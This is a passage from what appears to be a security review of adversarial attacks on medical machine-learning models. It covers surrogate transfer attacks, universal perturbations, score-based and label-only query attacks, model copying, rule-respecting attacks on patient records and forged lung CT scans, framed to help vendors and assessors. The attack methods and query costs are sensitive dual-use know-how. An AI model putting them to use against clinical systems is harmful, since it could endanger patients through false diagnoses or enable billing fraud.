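On the eye task, halving the surrogate's training data raised the target's AUC under attack from 0.56 to 0.75, which weakened the attack more than switching to other patients had. On chest X-rays, halving the data raised the AUC by only 0.03, and on lymph nodes the attack was slightly more effective with less data.

The likely reason is that an eye model starting from random weights needs many photographs to learn the task. One trained on 3,906 photographs reached an AUC of only 0.61 without an attack. If the half-sized surrogate was also a poor classifier, its gradient would have been a poor guide to the target's.

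Bortsova and colleagues also tested target models trained on little data, like those a hospital might train on its own patients' data. These targets were trained on a tenth of the first half of the data, while the surrogates were trained on all of the second half. In each row of the table, the target and surrogate were initialized the same way.

| Task | Starting weights | No attack | Right architecture | Wrong architecture |
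|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | Pre-trained | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Eye | Random | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Chest | Pre-trained | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Chest | Random | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Lymph node | Pre-trained | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Lymph node | Random | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The attacks hardly affected the small target models that started from random weights. This doesn't matter for the eye model, since a screening tool with an AUC of 0.61 would be useless anyway. The lymph node model is more interesting because it worked reasonably well and its AUC fell by only 0.03.

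The pre-trained eye model fell from 0.88 to 0.13, even though the attacker had none of its training records. A hospital that adapts a standard network to a few thousand private photographs therefore can't rely on keeping them secret to prevent attacks. The main data experiment didn't include pre-trained models, so the 0.12 disadvantage it found for an attacker without the eye records may not apply to such models.

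### Why other patients give a different model

A model learns real patterns from its training records, such as what a damaged retina looks like, but it also learns chance features of the patients in the sample. A surrogate trained on other patients learns the same real patterns but different chance features, so its decision boundary and the direction of its gradient differ slightly from the original model's.

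A linear model shows how much this matters. Suppose the target's weights are the real pattern plus a random error, and the surrogate's are the same pattern plus an independent error. Let $S$ be the squared length of the pattern, and $E_T$ and $E_A$ the squared lengths of the target's and attacker's errors. With many inputs, the two errors are nearly at right angles to each other and to the pattern, so the cosine between the gradients is roughly

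$$\cos\phi \approx \frac{S}{\sqrt{(S+E_T)(S+E_A)}} .$$

The errors shrink as the number of records grows. Suppose that with a full-sized training set the error is as large as the pattern, so all three quantities equal 1. A surrogate trained on the same records as the target would make the same error and have a cosine of 1, while one trained on the same number of different patients would have a cosine of 0.5. Halving the second surrogate's records doubles its error and lowers the cosine to 0.41. If that surrogate instead has the full number of records and the target has a tenth as many, the cosine falls to 0.21, which fits the finding that small targets starting from random weights were hard to attack.

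The lymph node result doesn't fit the linear model as well. That task had by far the most images, so the errors should have been small, yet losing the records reduced the attacker's success the most, possibly because many of the images come from the same microscope slide, so 147,000 images may represent far fewer patients. Deep networks also differ from one another because of their random starting weights, which the linear model leaves out.

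Collecting more records reduces sampling error, but it doesn't remove real differences between hospitals. In the invented alarm example, low oxygen is a sign of deterioration at the target's hospital. Suppose that at the attacker's hospital, nurses give extra oxygen to anyone who looks unwell, so the sickest patients often have the highest readings. A surrogate trained there would associate high oxygen with deterioration, and more records from that hospital would only strengthen the association. The attacker would then lower the oxygen reading instead of raising it, and the alarm would still sound.

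### Data from somewhere else

No published medical test appears to train the surrogate on one hospital's records and the target on another's. This is a serious gap because many realistic attackers are in this position. The two halves of Bortsova and colleagues' data came from the same collection, so they shared cameras and labelling methods. Their figures therefore probably understate how much attack success would fall if the attacker used another hospital's data.

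The closest evidence comes from everyday photographs. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) describe trying to test large technology companies' models without knowing what data to train a surrogate on. They then built two datasets for each of three simple tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, with one set of images from Bing and the other from Google. They removed unsuitable images by hand and kept 10,000 in each set. Even so, attacks were noticeably less effective when the surrogate and target were trained on images from different sources. Data from two hospitals probably differ more than images from two search engines.

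Alecci and colleagues also varied the share of each class in the training data and found that a mismatch between the attacker's data and the target model's could greatly weaken an attack. This matters in medicine because a public dataset may contain as many sick patients as healthy ones, while a screening clinic may refer one in twenty. An attacker could correct the balance fairly easily if the vendor has published the referral rate. The rarer class also seemed easier to target, so a vendor should test false alarms and missed disease separately.

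*TransferBreaker* (2026), a study of speech recognition, suggests that an attacker with public data can do almost as well as one with the target's own training data. The targets were trained on private recordings. On average, they got about 26% of words wrong when the attacker had only the public base model, and about 49% when the attacker trained a surrogate on the target's own data using the same defence. When the surrogate was trained on public recordings instead, the average was 43.1%, though the averages may not cover exactly the same tests. Both attackers who trained surrogates also knew how the defence worked, so the difference between 26% and 43.1% isn't due to data alone.

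Attackers may also obtain part of the training set through a leak, or generate synthetic records. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) includes both cases among ten attacker scenarios for tabular data. One type of attacker holds only a subset of the training set, for instance 10%. Another holds a different dataset from the same distribution, which could represent synthetic records or one bank's data used to attack another bank. Treating synthetic records this way overstates how closely they match the target's data, because a generator trained only on public patient records can't reproduce what is distinctive about the target's patients.

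A vendor that uses federated learning could fill the gap in the medical evidence with fairly little work. It could train a target model without one hospital's records, then train some surrogate models on that hospital's records alone and others on the same number of the target's own training records. The difference in attack success between the two sets of surrogates would measure how much an attacker loses by having the wrong hospital's data.

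### Attacks built without medical images

Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) seem to contradict all this. In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, they fooled medical classifiers by using everyday photographs to build universal perturbations, each a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image. They attacked three kinds of classifier: one that sorts skin photographs into seven conditions, one that sorts cross-sectional eye scans into four, and one that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. All the main models had started from ImageNet weights.

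To build each pattern, the researchers ran 100,000 photographs from a public collection, either ImageNet or Open Images, through the medical classifier and adjusted the pattern to change as many of the classifier's answers as possible. They then added it to medical test images. The pattern's magnitude was about 4% of an average image's for skin and chest images and 8% for eye scans, which the researchers describe as almost imperceptible.

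The patterns changed the Inception V3 network's answer for about 80% of skin photographs, 50% of chest X-rays and 40–60% of eye scans. Patterns built from the medical training images were more effective, while random patterns were much less effective than either.

The pattern hid most of the pneumonia on chest X-rays, even though it changed only 50% of the model's answers. It made the model call nearly every X-ray normal, and half of them were normal already, so only the other half could change. According to the researchers, this happened because the model had classified about 80% of the everyday photographs as pneumonia, so the pattern could change the most answers by pushing everything towards "normal".

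In the targeted tests, the attacker wanted every image to receive one chosen label. The table gives the percentage that did, including images that would have received the label without the attack.

| Label the attacker wants | Network | Built from medical images | Built from ImageNet | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mole | Inception V3 | 97.9 | 98.8 | 64.1 |
| Melanoma | Inception V3 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 14.5 |
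| Melanoma | VGG16 | 97.6 | 10.5 | 8.8 |
| No pneumonia | Inception V3 | 99.3 | 97.6 | 55.7 |
| Pneumonia | Inception V3 | 97.8 | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Abnormal blood vessels in the eye | ResNet50 | 99.7 | 35.5 | 26.1 |

For most combinations of label and network, everyday photographs worked almost as well as the medical images. The failures, such as melanoma on VGG16, are hard to predict without testing the attack on medical images, so an attacker who has none wouldn't know whether it had worked.

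The attacker in this study had the target's weights, because the method needs the medical classifier's gradient. Minagi and colleagues acknowledge this requirement but consider it a minor obstacle, since developers often publish medical models and an attacker might estimate the weights of one built on a standard network. The study therefore shows that an attacker with the weights hardly needs medical data, but not what an attacker with neither could do. This is compatible with Bortsova and colleagues' result, because their attacker had no weights and needed records to train a surrogate.

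Everyday photographs probably work because fine-tuning leaves a network fairly close to its ImageNet starting point, so it responds to both kinds of image. The researchers also trained Inception V3 from random weights and tested it with patterns twice as large as the earlier ones. On skin photographs, the ImageNet patterns changed 50.0% of answers, compared with 92.7% for patterns built from medical images. On chest X-rays the figures were 22.2% and 45.9%. But on eye scans they were 75.3% and 74.5%, so pre-training can't be the whole explanation.

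*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) supports the idea that the images matter less than the model the attacker uses to calculate the pattern. It attacks CLIP models, which link images with text, using public models as surrogates. Patterns built from ImageNet succeeded 69.2% of the time on average, and those built from another photograph collection succeeded 65.4%. However, both collections and the tests used everyday photographs.

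Vendors should worry most about an untested case, where the attacker has a public backbone and a folder of everyday photographs but no medical images or final weights. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) tested something similar in the opposite direction, using a chest X-ray model to build attacks on classifiers of everyday photographs. These attacks did much better than random noise, even though the attacker didn't know the targets' architecture, weights, training data or labels. With a downloaded backbone, a vendor could test in an afternoon whether attacks built from everyday photographs work on its medical model.

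### Keeping an altered record believable

With health records and vital signs, an attacker also needs to know what normal data look like. A slightly altered pixel looks like any other pixel, but a heart rate of 400 or a male patient recorded as pregnant would stand out. The most basic knowledge is the normal range of each value, which helps the attacker avoid impossible values but not impossible combinations of values.

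Suppose systolic and diastolic blood pressure have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.8, so patients with one high reading usually have the other. If the two readings are $a$ and $b$ standard deviations above average, a standard measure of how unusual the pair is, the squared Mahalanobis distance, is

$$d^2 = \frac{a^2 - 2\rho ab + b^2}{1-\rho^2} .$$

Raising both readings from average to one standard deviation above it gives $d^2 = 1.1$, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount gives $d^2 = 10$. If the readings follow a bell curve, more than half of all patients are at least as unusual as the first pair, but only about one in 150 is at least as unusual as the second. An attacker who knows only the ranges would think the two changes equally safe. Attackers can easily learn the correlation from public data, so a vendor shouldn't rely on it being secret.

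Other relationships are exact. Days in intensive care can't exceed days in hospital, and body mass index has to match height and weight. Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish rules like these from plausibility, meaning whether an expert would find the whole record coherent. A record can follow every rule and still be implausible.

An attacker who knows the rules can build them into the attack. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, describe a method that subtracts a penalty for each broken rule from the loss that the attacker is trying to raise:

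$$\mathcal{L}' = \ell(h(x), y) - \sum_i \text{penalty}(x, \omega_i).$$

Here $h$ is the model and $\omega_i$ is one of the rules. For the rule about intensive care, the penalty could be the number of excess days, or zero if there are none. The attack then looks for changes that fool the model without breaking the rules.

They tested this on intensive-care records from a public dataset with 30 such rules. The model predicted which patients would survive. The researchers altered only the records of patients whose deaths the model had predicted correctly, and they counted an attack as a failure if the altered record broke a rule. All the attackers had the model's weights. The figures are for a transformer built for tabular data.

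| Attack | Handles the rules? | Deaths predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 75.5% |
| LowProFool | No | 75.5% |
| CPGD, the penalty method | Yes | 75.2% |
| CAPGD, an improved version | Yes | 48.0% |

The attacker who ignored the rules achieved nothing, while the best attack that used them, CAPGD, made the model miss more than a third of the deaths it had predicted. CPGD also used the rules but gained only 0.3 points, so most of the improvement came from CAPGD's better search, which adjusts its step size and corrects some rule violations after each step. A fair test of the value of knowing the rules would compare CAPGD with and without them.

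Having many consistency rules doesn't prove that a model is safe either. In a 2023 study, Simonetto and colleagues attacked models that detect malicious network traffic, using data with 360 such rules. The two gradient attacks had no effect, but a search method that needs only the model's output probabilities cut one model's accuracy from 95.1% to 40.8%, though it didn't lower another model's accuracy at all. A vendor who claims that consistency rules protect a product should therefore test it with a search method as well as a gradient attack.

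*SurvAttack* (2024) misleads survival models, without seeing their weights, by replacing diagnosis codes with others of similar meaning. It scores each possible change by its effect on the prediction and by how similar the altered record is to the original. It chooses replacements using medical ontologies, which are structured dictionaries of clinical terms, and statistics on which codes occur together. Many ontologies are public. The statistics require real records, but they describe general medical practice, so another hospital's records might be good enough.

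Knowing the normal ranges and correlations in the training data helps an attacker only if the hospital checks its records against them. If the hospital's software accepts a heart rate of 400, an attacker gains nothing by learning the normal range. An assessor can measure how much knowing the correlations adds by running two sets of altered records through the hospital's existing checks, one that only stays within the normal ranges and one that also preserves the correlations, and counting how many of each get through.

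## Knowing the labels and seeing the outputs

An attacker without the weights or a good set of training records can still learn about a model from its outputs. How much they learn depends on what the model returns. In a threat model, "knows the outputs" can mean any of four different things, shown here for the invented retinal product.

| What the attacker has | Example | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
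| The list of possible labels | "Refer", "do not refer", "retake photograph" | Choosing a target |
| The label for their own input | "Refer" | Checking whether an attack worked, or training a copy |
| The confidence score | 0.83 for "refer" | Seeing whether a small change helped, even if the label stays the same |
| An explanation | A heat map of the photograph | Seeing which parts of the image mattered |

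Only the list of labels is available without a query, because a manual or regulatory summary may print it.

### When the attacker needs the list

An untargeted attack needs only the current label, but an attacker who wants the patient monitor to report a particular one of its eleven states has to know that the state exists. If the interface returns a score for every label, one query reveals all eleven. If it returns only the top label, the attacker discovers the states one by one, and a state that occurs in one record out of 500 will more likely than not be missing from the first 300 answers.

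Knowing the target label's name may not be enough for an attacker who sees only the model's output labels, because targeted attacks of this kind usually start from a real input that already gets that label, such as a record from a patient with an abnormal oxygen level. The attacker then makes this input more like the record they want to disguise.

When a model has only one possible wrong answer for a patient, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same for that patient, but they can differ if the model has a third output. For example, an untargeted attack on the retinal product might produce only "retake photograph", which delays the screening but doesn't hide the disease.

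### Estimating a gradient from scores

Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), which the 2020 monitoring study used on its random forest, replaces the gradient with measurements. The attacker raises one input slightly, lowers it slightly, and compares the two confidence scores:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{p(x + h e_i) - p(x - h e_i)}{2h}.$$

Here $h$ is the size of the change and $e_i$ means that only input $i$ changes. In the invented alarm model, the deteriorating patient had a heart rate of 0.60, an oxygen reading of 0.50 and a score of 0.550. Heart rates of 0.61 and 0.59 give scores of 0.557 and 0.542, a slope of about 0.74. The same test on oxygen gives a slope of about −0.50. After these four queries, the attacker knows which way to push each reading and that heart rate matters about 1.5 times as much as oxygen. The alarm sounded all four times, so an attacker who saw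 only the label could not have learned this from the same queries.

The cost is two queries per input for each gradient, and an attack may need several gradients.

| Input | Number of values | Queries for one gradient | Queries for ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record with fifteen features | 15 | 30 | 300 |
| Greyscale image, 28 × 28 pixels | 784 | 1,568 | 15,680 |
| Colour photograph, 299 × 299 pixels | 268,203 | 536,406 | 5,364,060 |

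Hiding the weights of a model that takes fifteen vital signs as input does little to stop attackers if the model returns precise scores and users can send it a few hundred records. For photographs, attackers need a shortcut, such as changing many pixels at once in a smooth pattern and keeping the change if the score falls.

### Searching with labels alone

A label changes only at the decision boundary, so an attacker who sees only the label has to find the boundary first. Suppose the attacker can tell only whether an alarm sounds. Lowering the patient's heart rate from 0.6 to 0.3 silences it, so the boundary is between those values. Halving the interval five times narrows it to between 0.525 and 0.534. At 0.534 the alarm still sounds, but raising the oxygen reading by 0.01 silences it. The attacker now knows to raise the oxygen reading. The same small change to the original record would not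 have revealed this, because the alarm would have kept sounding.

HopSkipJump finds a point on the decision boundary, tries many small random changes around it at once, and uses the resulting labels to estimate which way the boundary faces. It then takes a step in that direction, moves back towards the original input until it reaches the boundary again, and repeats.

The difficulty is choosing a good direction. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, give the distance to a locally flat boundary as

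$$r = \frac{R}{\cos\phi},$$

where $R$ is the shortest distance to the boundary and $\phi$ is the angle between the attacker's direction and the gradient. This is the same cosine that determines how well an attack transfers. For the earlier model with 10,000 inputs, it is typically about 0.01 in a random direction, so the boundary is about 100 times further away than it needs to be. Each query spent on improving the direction reduces the change that the attacker has to make.

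Newer attacks improve the direction much faster. They assume that every pixel will move up or down by the full budget. They then flip the direction of whole blocks of pixels and keep a flip if it brings the boundary closer. Liu and colleagues also start their attack from a pattern based on the image's mix of coarse and fine detail. They compared attacks on a ResNet-50 model, using 200 everyday photographs and a budget of 5% of the pixel range. The table shows the percentage of photographs for which each attack found any wrong answer within the query limit.

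| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0 | 15.0 | 20.5 | 21.0 |
| RayS | 16.5 | 25.0 | 89.5 | 100.0 |
| ADBA | 22.5 | 49.5 | 93.5 | 100.0 |
| New method | 55.0 | 66.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 |

HopSkipJump gained only half a percentage point from 4,000 extra queries, so the comparison probably understated what it can do. Even so, a vendor who tests a product only with HopSkipJump could seriously underestimate what an attacker can do with labels alone.

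The new method also fooled four commercial image-labelling services, including Google's, on 75–100% of photographs at the same budget, with about 20 queries per success. These services choose from a long list of labels, and some wrong labels may be close to the right one, so changing "refer" to "do not refer" could take more queries.

Targeted attacks take more queries. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that they usually need 10,000 to 50,000 when the attacker sees only labels. In its tests, using a public model as a surrogate to find a better starting point cut one attack's average from 10,522 queries to 2,350. Half of the images took no more than 12 queries, so the other half must have averaged about 4,700. As with transfer, this variation favours a fraudster who can choose among many patients.

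An image with the target label can also reduce the number of queries an attack needs. Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, used the edges in such an image to guide the search and needed nearly 70% fewer queries than earlier methods when few queries were allowed. A query limit is therefore less of an obstacle to an attacker who has a surrogate or suitable images.

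### One pattern for every patient

Koga and Takemoto (2022), in *Simple Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, used scores to build universal perturbations. They attacked the same three tasks as Minagi and colleagues, with the same limits on perturbation size, but without the weights or training images.

The method starts with a blank pattern. In each round, it picks a smooth wave at random, adds it to or subtracts it from the pattern, and sends the model a set of altered images. For an untargeted attack, it keeps the change if the model's total confidence in its original answers falls.

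The table gives the range over three networks, measured on images that played no part in building the pattern.

| Task | Number of labels | Answers changed | Changed by a random pattern | Given the most serious label | Given it with a random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs | 7 | 72–79% | 5–14% | 61–81% | 8–11% |
| Eye scans | 4 | 45–75% | 2–4% | 92–98% | 25% |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | 42–52% | 2–6% | 92–98% | 42–49% |

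The chest X-ray results show that the attacker's goal can matter even with only two labels if the same pattern has to work on every patient's image. As in Minagi and colleagues' test, the untargeted pattern pushed nearly all the images towards one label, so it changed only about half of the model's answers. A fraudster who wanted "pneumonia" every time would have got it for more than 90% of patients.

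Patterns meant to make every patient look healthy mostly did no better than random ones, although one made the VGG16 network miss nearly all the pneumonia cases. Koga and Takemoto think their search may stop too early when many images already have the target label. An attacker with the network's weights was able to make patients look healthy, so the weak result may reflect the search method more than any difficulty in hiding disease.

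On skin photographs, the pattern changed about 79% of Inception V3's answers, compared with about 90% for an earlier attack that used the weights. The attacker therefore achieved most of the same success using scores instead of weights. Part of the gap may be due to the number of images, since the earlier attack used 7,000 instead of 1,000.

The attack took a very large number of queries, although the researchers describe the number as small and don't report a count. The upper limit is 5,000 rounds multiplied by the number of images, or 1 million queries for chest X-rays, 4 million for eye scans and 5 million for skin photographs. These limits would double if each round had to test a wave both added and subtracted. With only 100 skin photographs, which lowers the limit to 500,000 queries (or 1 million if doubled), the pattern still changed more than half the answers of two networks and about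 30% of the third's.

Koga and Takemoto argue that the total number of queries matters little because the attacker can reuse the pattern on any number of images. This holds only if the interface answers the half-million queries needed to create the pattern. Their method also needs the model's scores, and they didn't test a version that uses only labels.

### Copying the model

An attacker can use the model's outputs to train a surrogate instead of starting a new search for each patient. Security researchers call this model extraction or model stealing. In a version described by Mahmood and colleagues, the attacker discards the original labels of some training images, sends the images to the target, and trains the surrogate on the labels it returns. The surrogate then learns the target's mistakes as well as its correct outputs. For the retinal product, the returned labels would also show the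 attacker which grades of damage count as "refer".

An attacker can recover a simple model exactly from its scores. In the alarm model, $z = \ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, so each score gives the value of $z$. Setting both readings to 0 gives $z = -0.6$, which is the constant. Setting only the heart rate to 1 gives 2.4, so its weight is 3, and setting only the oxygen to 1 gives −2.6, so its weight is −2. A logistic model with fifteen inputs would take 16 queries. If an interface accepts any values and returns precise scores, keeping such a model's weights secret doesn't stop an attacker from finding them.

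Copying a deep network takes far more queries, and the copy is only approximate. According to *DivQAT* (2025), an attack called KnockoffNets copies image classifiers using random public images. Two newer attacks also usually succeed but need millions of queries. Other methods can copy a model from its labels alone.

Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, copied a gallbladder cancer model and a COVID-19 model. Their attacker had no access to the training data and could send only a limited number of queries. Their method, QueryWise, also trains the copy on similar images that the attacker never sends to the target, so a query limit doesn't limit how many images an attacker can learn from.

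Copying attacks can also use ordinary images, once each, whereas a boundary search sends hundreds of near-identical versions of one image. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), which concerns language models, notes that each query may look plausible and that suspicious patterns emerge only over many queries. In a clinic, even the total number of queries could look normal, because a clinician who screens 30 patients a day for 250 days a year collects 7,500 labelled photographs without sending any extra queries.

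Whether 7,500 are enough depends on the starting weights. Bortsova and colleagues' eye surrogates started from random weights and were already much less useful when trained on about 20,000 photographs. A clinician's copy would therefore probably need to start from a pre-trained network.

An assessor should also ask how well attacks developed on the copy work against the target, because the two models can agree on nearly every patient and still have different gradients. Researchers who study copying as theft of intellectual property may report only how often the models agree.

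### What an explanation adds

Suppose a heat map highlights 5% of an image with 10,000 pixels. An attacker who can see scores and tests only those 500 pixels needs 1,000 queries instead of 20,000 to estimate a gradient. But the attacker loses the combined effect of small changes to the other 9,500 pixels. The map also doesn't show whether to brighten or darken a pixel.

Explanations of patient records can reveal more. If the bedside alarm displayed "heart rate raises risk, oxygen lowers risk", the attacker would know the sign of each input's effect without any test queries, which is all the attack in that example needs. Explanations can also help an attacker copy a model, because each answer shows which inputs mattered as well as the result. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025), a study of model stealing, cites several papers on this approach.

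### A system that chooses its questions

A medical questionnaire that adapts to the patient also reveals information through its choice of next question, which is itself an output. Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, rebuilt a research system that asks up to eight questions and then predicts whether a person is at high or low risk of dying within four years. The data were 182,630 responses to a US health survey, with 50 features such as age, smoking and difficulty walking. The system's accuracy was 89%, below the 95.5% it would have scored by answering "low risk" every time, because only 4.5% of people died. The AUC of 0.86 is a better measure of its quality.

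The attacks used the model's weights and had no query limit, so they are closer to a worst case than to what a patient or clinician could do by watching the questions. Liu tested six methods on 1,000 people whom the system had classified correctly. Averaged over seven budgets, or limits on how much the inputs could change, the methods changed between 33.1% and 64.7% of the answers. The largest budget covered the entire range of every feature, enough to turn an 18-year-old into an 85-year-old. The better figures to quote are those for the smallest budget, equivalent to about three years of age, at which the methods changed between 18.4% and 36.5% of the answers.

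To keep the altered responses believable, Liu wrote 247 medical rules. Some set ranges, some preserve correlations, and others set conditions, such as requiring a pregnant respondent to be a woman aged 15 to 50. Software then corrected responses that broke a rule. Liu claims a 97.6% success rate in generating plausible examples, but that figure is the share of combinations of method and budget that passed the range check (41 of 42), not the share of responses that were plausible. Only 35 of the 42 combinations kept the expected correlations before correction.

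Some of the rules concern glucose and blood pressure, which aren't among the 50 features. The published rules also don't appear to require that each altered value be an answer a person could give. For example, a person can report smoking or not smoking, but not a value 5% of the way between them.

An attacker without the weights could train a surrogate model on the system's answers. Liu cites earlier work, outside medicine, in which more than 84% of the altered inputs made using a surrogate fooled the target. An attacker may not need a surrogate for a short questionnaire. If all eight questions had yes-or-no answers, there would be at most 256 ways to complete it, and anyone allowed to retake it freely could try them all.

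### Can anyone send thousands of queries?

*STROKE* (2026), a study of query-limited attacks, notes that each query takes time, costs money and may count towards a rate limit. How tight these limits are depends on where the model runs.

A cloud interface accepts images from anyone with an account, and the images don't have to come from real patients. A program could send one every second. At a hypothetical price of $1 per image, the new label-only attack would cost about $130 per success, and the universal skin pattern would cost up to $10 million.

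A product installed in a hospital usually receives one image per patient from a camera or archive. Repeated versions of the same photograph would appear in the patient's record, where somebody might question them. An attacker can avoid this problem by using a test account or research server, which may accept any file as often as the user likes.

A *downloadable model* has no query limit. If the weights are readable, the attacker can calculate gradients directly and doesn't need queries. If the vendor has encrypted the weights or embedded them in a phone app, the attacker can still run the model offline, where the vendor can't see or count the queries.

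The table shows how long the query counts above would take in the first two cases, assuming one query a second in the cloud and 30 a day, 250 days a year, in a clinic.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Queries | Cloud | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a logistic model with fifteen inputs | Scores | 16 | 16 seconds | 1 day |
| Fool an image classifier once, any wrong answer | Labels | About 130 | 2 minutes | 4–5 days |
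| Fool it once, chosen answer | Labels | 10,000–50,000 | 3–14 hours | 1–7 years |
| Estimate one full gradient for a colour photograph | Scores | 536,406 | 6 days | 72 years |
| Build a universal pattern for skin photographs | Scores | Up to 5–10 million | 2–4 months | 670–1,330 years |

As the clinic column shows, most query attacks need more queries than a clinician could make through ordinary work. This is a good reason to check the query count before applying published black-box results to the billing clinician. Copying the model is the exception, because the clinician's normal caseload already supplies the labels.

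In the threat model for the retinal product, the vendor engineer and the partner sites already have the model's weights, so query limits hardly affect them. The limits matter much more for the hospital data scientist, who has a test account, and for an intruder who steals its password. An assessor should find out how many images a day the account accepts, whether it accepts the same image twice, and whether it returns scores that the clinic's screen doesn't show.

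## Knowing the devices, data flow and staff around the model

In ordinary clinical use, a reading passes through several devices, programs and people before anyone acts on it. In Newaz and colleagues' patient monitor, a device measures a vital sign, converts it to a number and sends it wirelessly to a phone, laptop or watch, which forwards it to a database. A central computer then prepares the data and runs the model. The result goes to a doctor, but the system may act on it first, for instance by giving a new dose of medicine.

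| Stage | What the attacker needs to know | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor or scanner | What it measures, how often, and what else measures the same thing | A second sensor contradicts the false reading |
| Network | Which links carry readable data | The attacker can't see or change anything |
| Storage | When the model reads the file | The change arrives too late |
| Preprocessing | How the software resizes, averages, compresses or checks the data | The change shrinks or disappears |
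| Model | The weights, or some substitute for them | The answer stays correct |
| Clinician | Who sees the answer, and what else they look at | Someone overrules it |

An attack has to get past every stage, so its chance of success is the product of its chances at each stage. Suppose an altered reading fools the model 90% of the time, half of those readings pass the system's checks, and a clinician accepts 40% of the wrong answers that remain. The attack causes a wrong decision 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 18% of the time. If perfect knowledge of the model let the attacker fool it every time, that would rise only to 20%. Learning enough about the checks to pass them 90% of the time would raise it to 32%.

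### Between the camera and the model

Suppose a retinal camera takes a photograph 2,048 pixels wide and the server shrinks it to 512 by averaging each block of 16 pixels. An attacker who doesn't know this designs the attack for the full-sized photograph, raising or lowering each pixel's value by 0.02. If the directions within a block are effectively random, the changes mostly cancel out, and the typical change that reaches the model is 0.02 / √16 = 0.005. An attacker who knows about the resizing can change all 16 pixels in the same direction and keep the full 0.02.

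File formats can also remove some of an attacker's changes to an image. If the camera saves 256 levels of brightness, rounding removes any change smaller than about 0.002 of the full brightness range. Lossy compression, such as JPEG, discards fine detail, which may include much of an invisible change.

Averaging over time protects monitors in the same way. Suppose a glucose monitor takes a reading every five minutes and the software averages the last six. If the patient's true level is a steady 100 mg/dL and the attacker changes one reading to 220, the average rises only to 120, still below the 125 that counts as high for someone who hasn't eaten. Two readings of 220 would raise it to 140.

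In most of the attacks described so far, the altered data appears to have gone straight into the model, so their success rates don't account for these losses. A vendor can measure the losses by running the same altered images once directly through the model and once through a test copy of the whole system.

Insiders have an advantage here because the details differ between hospitals. Finlayson and colleagues note that terms and their meanings vary considerably even between installations of the same vendor's record system. Image capture is less of an obstacle because clinics take medical images in set positions with set exposures. Unlike someone trying to fool a self-driving car, an attacker doesn't need a change that works from any angle or in any light.

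### Forging the scan

An attacker who can reach the data may not need to know anything about the model. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) showed this in *CT-GAN* by adding or removing signs of cancer in lung CT scans.

The researchers first tested whether an intruder could reach the scans. With a hospital's permission, they connected a small computer to the network between a CT scanner and the image archive, and then scanned a medical dummy. The scanner sent the images twice, once with no encryption and once over a connection that should have encrypted them but left them readable. Within ten minutes, the researchers had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff. The hospital's software supplier, which had over 2,000 installations worldwide, told them that its hospitals didn't encrypt this traffic because doing so wasn't common practice. Some hospitals may have started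 encrypting it since 2019, but an assessor should ask whether the hospital under review does.

To forge the scans, the researchers trained two neural networks to fill in a small missing region of a lung. They trained one on large nodules, which may be cancerous, and the other on tiny harmless ones. The training images came from a free collection of 888 scans, and each network took 26 hours to train on one graphics card.

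Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience then read 80 scans without knowing that the researchers had forged 60 of them. The researchers also ran a screening model that had won a $1 million lung cancer competition on the same scans. The table shows the number of wrong answers about whether a patient had cancer, judged against the patient's original scan.

| Scans | Radiologists wrong | Software wrong |
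|---|---|---|
| 30 with cancer added | 89 of 90 readings | 30 of 30 |
| 30 with cancer removed | 81 of 90 readings | 26 of 30 |
| 10 genuine, healthy | 0 of 30 readings | 0 of 10 |
| 10 genuine, with cancer | 1 of 30 readings | 0 of 10 |

These counts come from the study's detailed results, which don't fully match its text. Mirsky and colleagues write that the forgeries fooled the software every time, and *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) repeats the claim. But the software still found cancer in four of the 30 scans with cancer removed. The text also gives the success rate for removals as 94% in one place and 95.8% in another. Both are closer to the share of nodules that the radiologists missed (95%) than to the share of patients (90%). The patient figure is better to quote because one remaining nodule is enough to send someone for more tests.

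The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, half of them forged. The attack still succeeded for 70% of the added cancers and 90% of the removals according to the results section, or 60% and 87% according to the introduction. Knowing about the attack helped little with removals, as the radiologists correctly identified two and wrongly reported five where nobody had removed anything.

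A cruder forgery did much worse. When the researchers used software to paste a stored image of a real nodule into healthy scans, one radiologist recognised all ten fakes but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. Mirsky and colleagues' own method had a 60–70% success rate among radiologists who knew about the attack. That is a fairer comparison than the near-perfect rate they cite, which comes from radiologists who didn't know. The gap is still large, and it suggests that a forger needs to know how a nodule fits into the tissue around it.

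The study has other limits. The forgery networks were trained on scans from the same public collection as the test scans, so forgeries might look less convincing on another hospital's scanner. The radiologists apparently judged each scan alone, whereas in a clinic they might have an earlier scan of the same patient. The hospital test used a dummy, so nobody has shown the whole attack, from intercepted scan to wrong diagnosis.

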